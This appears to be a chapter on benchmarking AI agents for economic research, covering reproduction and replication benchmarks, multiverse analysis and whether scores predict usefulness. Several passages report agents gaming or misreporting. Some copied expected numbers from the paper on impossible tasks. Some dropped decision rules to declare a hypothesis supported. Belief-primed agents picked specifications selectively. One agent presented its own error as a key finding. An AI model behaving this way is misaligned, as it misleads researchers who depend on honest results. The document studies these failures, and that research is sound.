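Most of what economists publish is analysis, which collecting figures and nowcasting don't cover. The easiest way to test an agent on analysis is to have it reproduce a published study's results from the original data, then compare its results with the published tables. Replication, which tests a study's claim with new data, is harder because someone has to find the data and the claim may not hold up. Many research questions have no agreed answer to grade against, because competent economists can analyse the same data in different ways and reach different results.

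### Running the original code

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) presents SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives a study's data and code, with the title and authors' names removed. The agent runs the code and answers questions about the results, such as whether an effect is significant at the 5% level or what a coefficient is to three decimal places. The 221 tasks come from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. None are from economics, although economists use the same programming languages (R, Stata and Python).

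The researchers first ran each study's code three times and kept only the results that matched the published ones every time, so a wrong answer is the agent's fault, not the study's. They also included ten tasks that are impossible because the data are unavailable, where the correct answer is to say so. The table shows averages over three runs.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
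|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks without an answer because the code failed | 0% | 17.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised when the agent also had the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Each paper has about four tasks. If errors were independent, Claude Code would get all four right in 0.934⁴ = 76% of papers, which is close to the actual 78.0%. The same calculation for Codex gives 15%, less than half its actual 35.8%, so its errors were concentrated in certain papers. Many of those papers had code that didn't run on a new computer, because an R package was missing or a file path existed only on the original author's machine. Claude Code fixed these problems every time.

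*REPRO-Bench* (2025) had agents judge how reproducible each of 112 social science papers was, and the best agent was right 36.6% of the time. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but an agent that gets 93.4% of results right is already useful to a journal that checks authors' code before publication.

The last row of the table shows a risk of giving an agent the published paper in such a check. The paper raised Claude Code's overall score slightly, to 94.5%, but on the impossible tasks the agent often copied the expected number from it. In an earlier draft of *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues also told agents to explore alternative approaches and select the results closest to the published ones. Codex then recognised only 60% of the impossible tasks and Claude Code 70%. Since the agents had the paper in this test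 too, the instruction seems to have made Codex worse at recognising impossible tasks, but not Claude Code. These percentages are rough because there were only ten impossible tasks.

### Rebuilding an analysis from its description

An agent can run existing code without understanding the statistics, so Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) withheld the code in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*. They used 48 papers that human replicators had already reproduced, 29 of them from economics journals. A language model read each paper and wrote a description of its methods without any results. The agent received this description, the original data and copies of the tables with the numbers removed. It then wrote a Python program to fill in each table, and the researchers' software compared every cell with the published value.

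The best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness, matched the sign of 91% of the coefficients it estimated. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of its estimates also fell within the original 95% confidence interval. The agent's percentages cover only the 4,180 of 5,149 coefficients it produced, so it got the sign right for about 74% of the total.

The harness affected results here, as it does in web browsing. GPT-5.4 matched only 78% of signs in another harness, mini-SWE-agent, the lowest result of the seven combinations. In OpenCode it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other agents and cost more to run, so part of its lead came from extra work.

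Kohler and colleagues had another model trace the discrepancies to their causes. The most common cause was that the paper didn't fully describe what its code did. For example, one paper doesn't specify which number stands for the Democratic Party in its data. Claude Code assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. A human economist without the code would have had to guess too. Some other discrepancies came from the comparison itself, such as when the paper reported dollars and the data were in cents.

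Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found similar gaps in a published study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, Claude Code and Codex reproduced the study's 72 coefficients exactly. With a description of the statistical models but no code, they usually missed the exact numbers but matched the sign and significance more than 91% of the time. The study and its supplement left out four decisions about preparing the data. One was how to handle 999,996, the value the survey recorded when someone didn't state their household income. If an agent treats that value as income, adding one such household to two with incomes of 30,000 and 50,000 raises the average from 40,000 to about 360,000.

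Repeated runs also gave different numbers. When Kohler and colleagues had two agents reproduce 20 papers three times, the grade for more than 80% of tables varied by at most one letter. But in comparisons between runs, about half of the coefficients differed by a statistically significant amount. An economist could reasonably rely on one run to see whether a paper's results broadly hold, but not to determine the exact size of an effect.

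These results are evidence against using browsing failures to set an upper limit on what agents can do for economists. In Liu and Quan's browsing tests, o4-mini often failed because a site blocked it or because it couldn't operate a menu or read a chart. None of these problems arises when a researcher downloads the data and gives the agent the files. GPT-5.4 is much newer than o4-mini, so the comparison doesn't show how much one agent's browsing and statistical skills differ. But it does show that an economist could lose a lot by ruling out an agent for statistical work because of a poor browsing score.

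### Testing a claim with new data

Browsing matters more in replication. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) contains 39 published claims, ten of them from economics, that human teams had already tested on new data. Twenty held up and 19 did not. The agent reads the paper, searches the web for new data, plans and runs an analysis, and decides whether the claim holds. It holds if the effect is statistically significant at the 5% level and follows the same pattern as in the original study. After the search, every agent receives the data that the human team used, so a failed search doesn't affect the later stages.

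| | Found at least one needed source | Found all needed sources | Score for running the analysis (of 100) | Same verdict as the human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.2% | 15.8% | 95.1 | 76.9% |
| o3 | 57.9% | 15.8% | 95.2 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 10.5% | 80.5 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.9% | 15.8% | 69.1 | 48.7% |

GPT-5 and o3 ran the analyses well but rarely found all the data. The search test covered only 19 claims, so 15.8% is three claims. The grader also accepted only the sources the human team had used, though another dataset might have worked just as well. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may search much better.

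Running the analysis well didn't guarantee the right verdict. GPT-5 and o3 had almost the same score for running the analysis, but GPT-5 agreed with the human team on four more claims. An agent that always answered "the claim holds" would have agreed on 20 of the 39 claims (51.3%), more than GPT-5-mini did. Claims that failed to replicate are needed to test whether an agent can judge evidence. If all 39 had held up, always giving that answer would have scored 100%.

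### Two control groups and two answers

A specification is one complete set of choices about data, variables and statistical method. The minimum wage study from the first section shows how much one choice can matter. Restaurant employment fell by 1% in the state that raised its minimum wage and grew by 2% in the neighbouring state. Suppose the economist could also use three distant states as the control group. Their restaurant employment had moved similarly to the first state's for years, then fell by 0.5% in the year after the minimum wage rise.

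| Control group | Change in the control group | Estimated effect | Jobs, out of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring state | +2% | −1 − 2 = −3 points | 6,000 lost |
| Three distant states | −0.5% | −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5 points | 1,000 lost |

Both choices are reasonable. The neighbouring state has a similar climate and regional economy, but if diners cross the border for cheaper meals, some of its growth results from the minimum wage rise, and the comparison exaggerates the job losses. The distant states avoid this problem but may have had economic troubles of their own. If the standard error is one percentage point in both cases, the effect of −3 is statistically significant and the effect of −0.5 is not, so two careful economists could report different conclusions.

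Real studies involve many such choices. Two control groups, three time periods, two definitions of employment and two sets of control variables already give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. In a multiverse analysis, researchers estimate all the defensible combinations and report how much the result varies.

Agents working independently don't all choose the same specification. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents independently analyse ten years of trading in a large American index fund. One question was how fast trading volume had changed. The middle half of the agents' estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, almost entirely because some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half of estimates spanned at most 0.25 points. Both measures are reasonable, but they can move in opposite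 directions. If the number of shares traded falls by 3% and the price rises by 10%, dollar volume rises by 0.97 × 1.10 − 1 = 6.7%.

Written reviews by other AI systems barely reduced the disagreement among the agents. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it a great deal, but mostly because they imitated those reports. An economist who finds that several agents agree should therefore check whether they worked independently.

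### Reanalysing 324 finance papers

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, applied the same idea to a whole literature. Each of the 324 papers they examined uses one of 13 natural experiments, events such as a rule change that affects some firms and not others. For each paper, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rebuilt the data and tried to reproduce the main estimate. The agents then listed the choices behind that estimate, typically 26 with 215 options in total.

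A separate agent rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid. It dropped the invalid ones and combined the remaining options for the four to eight most important choices. This gave 192 specifications for the median paper and 62,409 overall. The agent also fixed the method for judging statistical significance before any agent estimated an alternative specification, so that nobody could choose the method based on the results.

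| Claims of a positive or negative effect | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate reproduced | 42% (128 of 305) |
| Main estimate reproduced when agents found the authors' data or code | 83% (15 of 18) |
| Average share of specifications with the published sign | 68% |
| Average share with the published sign and *p* below 0.10 | 25% |
| Claims for which no specification met both conditions | 23% |

The reproduction rate of 42% is weaker than Kohler and colleagues' results, but the task was harder. Kohler and colleagues supplied the original data and used only papers that people had already reproduced. Gao and Xiao's agents had to reassemble the data for more than 300 papers from databases that publishers had updated since the original studies. In 87% of the failures for which both sample sizes were known, the rebuilt sample differed in size from the published one by more than 1%. Gathering the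 right data seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the statistics, so an agent's skill with data sources matters more than the strong results on supplied data suggest.

The difficulty of rebuilding the data also lowers the 25% figure. The average was 41% for claims that the agents had reproduced and 14% for the rest. Gao and Xiao could identify the paper's own specification for 114 of the reproduced claims. That specification kept the published sign and significance for 81% of the 114 claims. It didn't for the others mainly because the agents often used a different method to judge significance. Among specifications that differed from the paper's own by one choice, an average of 64% kept the result, compared with 47% among those that differed by three or more.

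For 16% of all the claims, a single choice decided the result. One paper studied a state law that took effect at different times in different states, and the agents tried three modern methods for such cases. The claim held in 100% of specifications with one method, 81% with another and 2% with the third. The choice of control group usually mattered less than in the minimum wage example. In the 81 papers where it varied, it changed the share of specifications supporting the claim by 8 percentage points on average. In the 213 papers where the definition of the outcome varied, it changed that share by 17 points on average.

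A low share doesn't prove a claim false. If the true effect is −3 and one defensible specification uses so little data that its standard error is 2.5, the estimate could be exactly right and still not be statistically significant. Gao and Xiao also ran the procedure only once per paper, so another set of agents might have listed different options. The scale is still impressive, because in an earlier project they cite, human teams needed an average of 13 working days to reproduce one article and check its robustness, even with the authors' data and code.

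The agents also checked one another's work with some success. In the first round of audits, they found critical errors in the programs for 49 papers, and other agents corrected all of these errors. At the end, 108 less severe problems remained unresolved, 14 of which could have changed an estimate.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

Defensible choices become a problem when someone picks among them to get a preferred result. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether a stated belief is enough to make agents do this. Their question closest to economics was whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same survey data and the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. A short paragraph gave half of the agents an anti-immigration view and the other half a pro-immigration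 view. Each agent tried 100 specifications over ten rounds and chose one to report.

Agents with an anti-immigration view tended to report that immigration lowers support for the welfare state, while those with a pro-immigration view tended to report that it raises support. Their estimates differed on average by 2.0 percentage points of support for each one-point increase in the immigrant share of the population. Among 42 human teams who had analysed the same data, the gap between the two camps was 2.8 points. A smaller gap appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with people's attitudes.

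The two groups started with nearly identical results, which diverged as the agents explored. The pro-immigration agents more often measured immigration by the flow of new arrivals, which tends to give positive effects, while the anti-immigration agents more often used the stock of immigrants already in the country, which tends to give negative ones. The agents also interpreted the same result differently. When two agents found a small negative effect in a simple regression, one treated it as evidence and the other as a sign that the regression needed more controls. The gap between the groups widened again when the agents chose which specification to report.

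Reviewers passed most of the individual reports. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports from all four of the study's questions. Three human experts reviewed each report in a sample of 40, and the majority passed 78% of them. The AI agreed with the human majority on 70% of that sample, which is about what chance alone would produce if the AI also passed 86% of the sample (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 ≈ 70%). A reviewer who sees only the final report also can't tell that the agent tried 99 other specifications.

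Other experiments suggest that a belief alone doesn't always have this effect. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave the same immigration question to newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. An anti-immigration belief changed the methods they chose but not their average estimates or conclusions. But explicitly telling Claude Code to find support for the hypothesis raised the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. The agent had dropped the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant.

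The newer models may be less easily swayed, but the set-up also differed. Miao and colleagues' agents had to pick one specification out of 100, which made selective reporting easy, while these agents reported many estimates together. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) also found that describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But agents told to look for support confirmed the hypothesis far more often, even among analyses that passed an AI audit. An economist can reduce the risk by wording the request neutrally and setting the decision rule before the agent sees any results.

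### Code that runs and still gives the wrong effect

Some disagreements between analyses come from plain mistakes. To detect them, *CAUSALVERIFY* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can carry a causal analysis through to the right estimate, but not whether it can find errors in somebody else's analysis. The main test has 100 simulated datasets, each with a reference estimate from a fixed statistical method. The model reads the research question and a preview of the data, then writes an R program in a single attempt. An estimate passes if it is within 50% of the reference, so for a reference of −3, anything from −4.5 to −1.5 passes.

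Even with this generous margin, the seven models in the main comparison got between 10 and 88 datasets correct. Of the 426 programs that ran without an error, 66 (15.5%) failed the check, 40 because their estimate was outside the margin and 26 because they gave no usable estimate. With a margin of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%.

Comparing several models wouldn't have caught every mistake. In an early trial, models from two different companies returned the same wrong estimate, 5.075 instead of 1.428, because both misused a statistical package in the same way.

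Zhang and colleagues also examined how much the models' success depends on research design, which covers decisions such as the comparison group and the period. No browsing task tests this skill. Nine models read descriptions of 23 real studies and chose a design before writing code to analyze simulated data that matched each study. With their own designs, they recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases, compared with 51.5% when they were given a reference design and its technical conventions.

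The low percentages probably understate what a working economist would get. The models had one attempt and couldn't debug their programs, and some hit the output length limit. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Code could fix broken code and rerun it. Claude models had helped write the reference designs, and the two Claude models in the test gained the most from them. Excluding those two, the rate still rose from 9.3% to 39.4% with the reference designs.

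Zhang and colleagues describe their reference method as a fixed yardstick rather than the only correct analysis. Such a yardstick works for simulated data when the task specifies the quantity to estimate, but it works less well for a question like the one about the minimum wage.

### Grading without a single right answer

If a benchmark's reference answer for the minimum wage study were −3, an agent that chose the distant states and reported −0.5 would fail, although its choice might be the better one. A margin wide enough to accept −0.5 would also accept −5.5. And an agent that reported −3 would pass even if it had tried 24 specifications and picked the most dramatic. Other qualities of the analysis are possible to grade:

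| Quality | What a grader would check | In the minimum wage study |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Whether the comparison can support a causal claim, and whether the agent tested what it could | Did restaurant jobs grow at the same rate in both places before the rise? |
| Disclosure | Whether a reader can see what the agent tried and why it chose its main result | Does the report give both −3 and −0.5 and mention diners crossing the border? |
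| Robustness | How often the conclusion survives other defensible choices | Both estimates are negative, but only one is significant |

Gao and Xiao's method of rating options can be used to grade assumptions without knowing the right answer. Their written criteria rule out, for example, controlling for something the policy itself affects. In the minimum wage study, that could be restaurant prices. If restaurants respond to higher wages by raising prices and then lose customers and staff, holding prices constant hides part of the effect. A grader can spot this problem before seeing any estimate. In Gao and Xiao's study of 324 papers, the rating agent judged 52% of the options valid, 27% questionable and 21% invalid.

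Gao and Xiao had an agent identify the analysis choices that most threatened each paper's claim and look for what its authors had written about them. The authors did not mention 42% of these choices and gave a reason or a check for only 7%. A second AI coder found omissions somewhat less often in a sample of the papers, so the exact share is uncertain. Agents could easily disclose more, since software can record every specification they run. Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the prompts as well, because readers would otherwise not know whether someone had asked the agent to find support for a hypothesis.

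The simplest measure of robustness is the share of specifications that keep the result. Miao and colleagues propose another, the *m*-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that agents could defensibly have run:

*m* is twice the share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, or twice the share with a result at or above it, whichever is smaller.

For the immigration question, their agents produced 4,392 specifications that passed review. One human team had reported a strongly negative effect with an *m*-value of 0.03, meaning only about 66 of the 4,392 results were at least as negative (2 × 66 / 4,392 = 0.03). A reader would want to know why that team's result differed so much from most of the agents' results.

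A correct analysis would look unusual and have a low *m*-value if most agents made the same mistake, as the models that returned 5.075 did. The list of specifications may also be incomplete. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 analytical decisions recovered from one set of AI analyses didn't fit the fixed list of categories, and at least one of these decisions changed the conclusion. A grader also has to check who chose the alternatives, because an agent could make its result look robust by testing only small variations on it.

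Grading these qualities takes expert judgement, and experts disagree. When Miao and colleagues had three people review the same reports, agreement between pairs of reviewers was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark of economic analysis would need several economists to grade each answer, or a detailed rubric that economists had agreed on beforehand.

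## Evidence on whether scores predict usefulness to researchers

The benchmarks and experiments in the earlier sections tested what agents can do alone, from looking up an interest rate to reanalysing finance papers. None measured how much agents helped an economist, so the evidence on whether scores predict usefulness is indirect. It comes from an experiment with one AI product, correlations between benchmarks, and tests of agents on paid work outside economics.

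### What a direct test needs

A central bank with a large research staff could run a direct test. It would pick agents of about the same age with different browsing scores, and run each one several times on a benchmark like EconWebArena, in the harness its economists would use. It would then randomly assign the agents to economists for projects such as building a dataset of regional wages, nowcasting retail sales and reproducing a published study. If economists chose their own agents, the most skilled users might all choose the same one and make it look more useful than it is.

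For each project, the bank would record the hours spent, including time checking the agent's work. Someone who already knew the right figures would count the remaining errors. Other economists would grade the quality of the work without knowing which agent had helped, because a grader who had seen the leaderboard might favour work done with the top agent.

Some economists would also have to do the projects without an agent. Otherwise the bank could rank the agents but couldn't tell how many hours each one saved.

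### Why small comparisons mislead

Noise in either measurement makes the two look less related than they are. Reliability is the share of the measured differences between agents that is real. Suppose browsing scores have a reliability of 0.7, and the measure of usefulness, which rests on a few economists and a few projects, has a reliability of 0.5. If the true correlation between browsing ability and usefulness is 0.8, the correlation in the data will tend to be

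0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.47.

The whole drop from 0.8 to 0.47 comes from noise, which causes the same attenuation as random errors in a regression. Someone who saw only the 0.47 might wrongly conclude that browsing scores are a mediocre guide.

With few agents, even the 0.47 is very uncertain:

| Number of agents | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.47 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.55 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.04 to 0.76 |
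| 50 | 0.22 to 0.66 |

Data on six agents would be compatible with a strong positive correlation, no correlation, or a fairly strong negative one. The confidence interval excludes zero only with at least 18 agents. With 50 agents, the interval is much narrower but no longer contains the true correlation of 0.8, because measurement noise lowers the expected correlation to 0.47 and adding agents doesn't reduce that noise. Using four times as many projects per agent would raise the reliability of the usefulness measure from 0.5 to 0.8, and the expected correlation from 0.47 to 0.60.

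A small comparison can also make the relationship look too strong, especially if it mixes old and new agents. Here are six hypothetical ones:

| Agent | Browsing score | Hours saved per project |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | 10% | 3 |
| 2024, second | 15% | 2 |
| 2024, third | 20% | 1 |
| 2026, first | 70% | 10 |
| 2026, second | 75% | 9 |
| 2026, third | 80% | 8 |

Across all six agents, the correlation between browsing score and usefulness to researchers is 0.93. Within each year it is −1, so the 2026 agent with the lowest browsing score is the most useful to an economist.

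### 288 researchers with and without ChatGPT

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI product helps researchers. At seven events between February and November 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team received a published study from economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two new robustness checks.

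Some teams worked without AI and some used ChatGPT as an assistant. In the rest, ChatGPT led the work, and the researchers had to pass it the files without reading the article or looking at the code.

| | Without AI | Assisted by ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
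| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The difference between the first two columns measures ChatGPT's usefulness to researchers. Teams with ChatGPT's help were slightly less likely to reproduce the results and took 11 minutes longer, but both differences could be due to chance. They also found about one fewer major error per team, meaning an error that could affect a study's claims, and this difference is statistically significant. ChatGPT could reproduce 37% of the results with minimal supervision, yet it brought no measurable benefit to researchers who already succeeded 94% of the time. A benchmark that tests agents alone would measure the 37% success rate but not whether the agent helps researchers.

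Researchers' impressions of the benefit were also unreliable. In focus groups in April 2025, members of the AI-assisted teams said ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no speedup. Economists surveyed about how much time their agents save could make the same mistake.

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the 37% is weak evidence about current agents. In the SocSci-Repro-Bench tests, which used different studies, Claude Code reproduced 93.4% of results from the original code without help. The missed errors may be a more lasting problem, because if people check less carefully when they have an assistant, a better assistant won't necessarily change that.

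The experiment can't show whether scores predict usefulness, because every team with AI used the same product. The teams also had all their data from the start and had little need to browse. But the results do give an idea of how large a direct test would have to be. Among the AI-assisted teams, the time needed to reproduce the results had a standard deviation of roughly 85 minutes. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20-minute difference between two agents, each agent would need about

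2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 85² / 20² ≈ 280 teams.

Brodeur and colleagues had 35. A test in which each team worked with several agents in turn could manage with fewer.

### Benchmark scores that rise together

The main argument that scores predict usefulness is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The research organisation Epoch AI compared how models rank on more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If a general ability contributes to all these scores, a browsing score would partly measure it.

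Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a similar pattern across 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025. He compares it to the general factor that psychologists find in intelligence tests, where people who do well on one kind of problem tend to do well on the rest. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single dimension accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and every listed benchmark has a positive weight on it.

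This argument calls for caution because Epoch AI's correlations compare benchmarks only with each other, not with how much the models help people. Scores on two exams can be closely correlated even if neither predicts how well someone does a job. The correlations also mix models of different ages, like the six hypothetical agents above. Epoch AI warns about this, noting that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which would rank in a similar order on almost any test. Some pairs of benchmarks also have only five models in common.

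Browsing may also depend on a narrower skill. Epoch AI found signs of a second, much weaker dimension, on which models score highly if they are good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because older Claude models scored highest on it. The benchmarks with the largest positive weights test office work and computer use, which are closer to browsing than maths exams are. A high browsing score could therefore partly reflect skill with software, which is of limited help in tasks such as choosing a control group.

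Researchers disagree on how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two or three abilities, and attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to sets of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

### Tests on freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients paid for. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including data analysis, architecture and video animation. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the agent's finished product with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

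| Date of results | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Part of the rise comes from better harnesses and larger budgets. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that in July a second agent inspected each product and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of the other models.

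Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, which is closer to economic research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the agents by the standards they would apply to an employee. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, including drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric's criteria. Agents did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

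Neither test measures how much an agent helps a person, and many of the freelance projects are unrelated to economics. But both measure how well agents complete whole pieces of work, so they are a useful comparison for the three meanings of "predict" (ranking agents, forecasting how useful they are, and forecasting the gain from a higher score).

### Choosing between agents

The general-ability argument best supports using scores to rank agents. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, then with a rank correlation of 0.68, the model that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other in about 75% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. An economist choosing between an agent that scores 20% on browsing and one that scores 70% can probably rely on the ranking.

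The 75% includes many pairs that are easy to rank, though, such as a model from 2023 and one from 2025. Economists usually choose among recent models, whose ranking often depends on the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. In FinRetrieval, the agent that came last with web search came first with a database.

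Results on real work are no clearer. Google released Gemini 3 with a table in which the model had the best score on 19 benchmarks. On the Remote Labor Index, Gemini 3 Pro completed three of the 240 projects and Grok 4, an older model, completed five, but a difference of two projects could easily be chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the model as state of the art at browsing, yet on Epoch AI's work tasks Astra only tied with Fable 5.1.

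A benchmark can have flaws and still rank agents correctly. If 30% of the tasks are broken and every agent fails them, agents that would otherwise score 80% and 60% will score 56% and 42%, but their order won't change. Flaws distort the ranking when they affect some agents more than others, for example when a website blocks only one of them.

### Forecasting how much an agent helps

An agent's browsing score may overstate the share of an economist's projects it can complete. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 62.3% of WebArena-Pro's web tasks but only about 21% of the freelance projects. If an economist's projects were as hard as the freelance ones, the browsing score would overstate the share the agent could complete by a factor of about three.

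Even a score that ranks agents correctly can give a poor forecast of how much work they can automate. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the Remote Labor Index's human judges with AI graders. According to 新智元, the AI graders put the new models in roughly the right order, but gave GPT-5.5 nearly three times the automation rate that human judges did, and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. That would put the two models at around 19% and 21%, instead of 6.3% and 8.3%. Someone using the AI grades would still have picked the better model, but would have expected far too much from either when planning a budget.

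Caban offers a way of thinking about how such errors build up. He multiplies the validity of a benchmark's tasks, of its simulated users and of its grading. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, what remains is at most

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%.

EconWebArena has no simulated users, so with the same losses in the other two stages its validity would be 0.70 × 0.75 = 53%. These percentages are only illustrative. Caban calls the model a conceptual bound rather than a proved theorem, and he couldn't quantify the grading stage for any benchmark he examined. A validity of 42% also can't be converted into a correlation with usefulness. The model is a good reason to distrust a forecast based on a score alone, but it can't be used to estimate how wrong the forecast will be.

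Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that benchmarks measure the wrong thing altogether. They define utility as the change in what a person can achieve because they used an AI system, which is what Brodeur and colleagues' comparison of teams with and without ChatGPT measures. They examined 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law, and describe three ways in which a good score can hide poor results:

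- **The score measures a stand-in.** AI systems that scored well on coding tests still introduced security flaws in nearly 40% of the programs they wrote. In economics, the stand-in could be a correct figure from a series that doesn't suit the study.
- **The score covers only the short term.** Students may finish exercises faster with AI but remember less. An economist who relies on an agent for a year might become worse at spotting a wrong series.
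- **The average hides who benefits.** An agent may help macroeconomists a lot and labour economists very little.

None of Mondal and Bhardwaj's 28 cases comes from economics. All of them are failures, so they show that high scores can mislead but not how often they do. Mondal and Bhardwaj's stronger point is that a forecast has to account for the user. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, assisted teams with more AI experience seemed to find coding errors faster, although the evidence was weak. If that is right, the same agent, with the same browsing score, would help two economists with different AI experience by different amounts.

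### What a higher score adds

A higher browsing score may make an agent only slightly more useful, even if the scores rank agents perfectly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

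Suppose three generations of an agent score 40%, 60% and 80% on browsing, while experts accept 10%, 13% and 16% of their research reports. The correlation is 1, and the newest agent is the best at both. But each 20-point rise in the browsing score brings only three more accepted reports in a hundred, so a research department that expected usefulness to double along with the score would greatly overestimate the gain.

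However, the Remote Labor Index suggests that agents are improving at open-ended work. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, and many of its projects have no single right answer. Research may be harder for agents than freelance work because a researcher often has to work out what the question is, rather than being told by a client what to produce. But a gap that exists in November 2026 may close soon.

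The need to check an agent's work limits the gain here too. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every output, so a score of 65% on Epoch AI's tasks doesn't mean that the agents can take over 65% of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A researcher who missed this error could have published a false result, even if the rest of the work was good.

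On another task, making basic charts, Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable result on the first attempt. Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it. But the November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard for employees.

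The value of a higher browsing score also depends on why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so a higher browsing score would suggest that a model had improved at econometrics too. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Training a model on more websites would then improve its browsing but not its econometrics.

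Benchmark scores would look much the same whether AI skills improve together because they share an underlying ability or because developers work on all of them. Epoch AI takes the second dimension in the scores as slight evidence that developers' choices are the reason, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced maths as a result. If so, browsing scores would stop predicting usefulness once developers started to favour browsing over other skills.

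Developers have reasons to tailor their training to popular benchmarks, because high scores bring them customers and prestige. Branford and Kraft (2026) describe in *The Benchmark Trap* how developers can do this without using a benchmark's actual questions. A past correlation between browsing scores and general ability may therefore not hold for the next model, particularly if a benchmark like EconWebArena became a standard that developers compete on.

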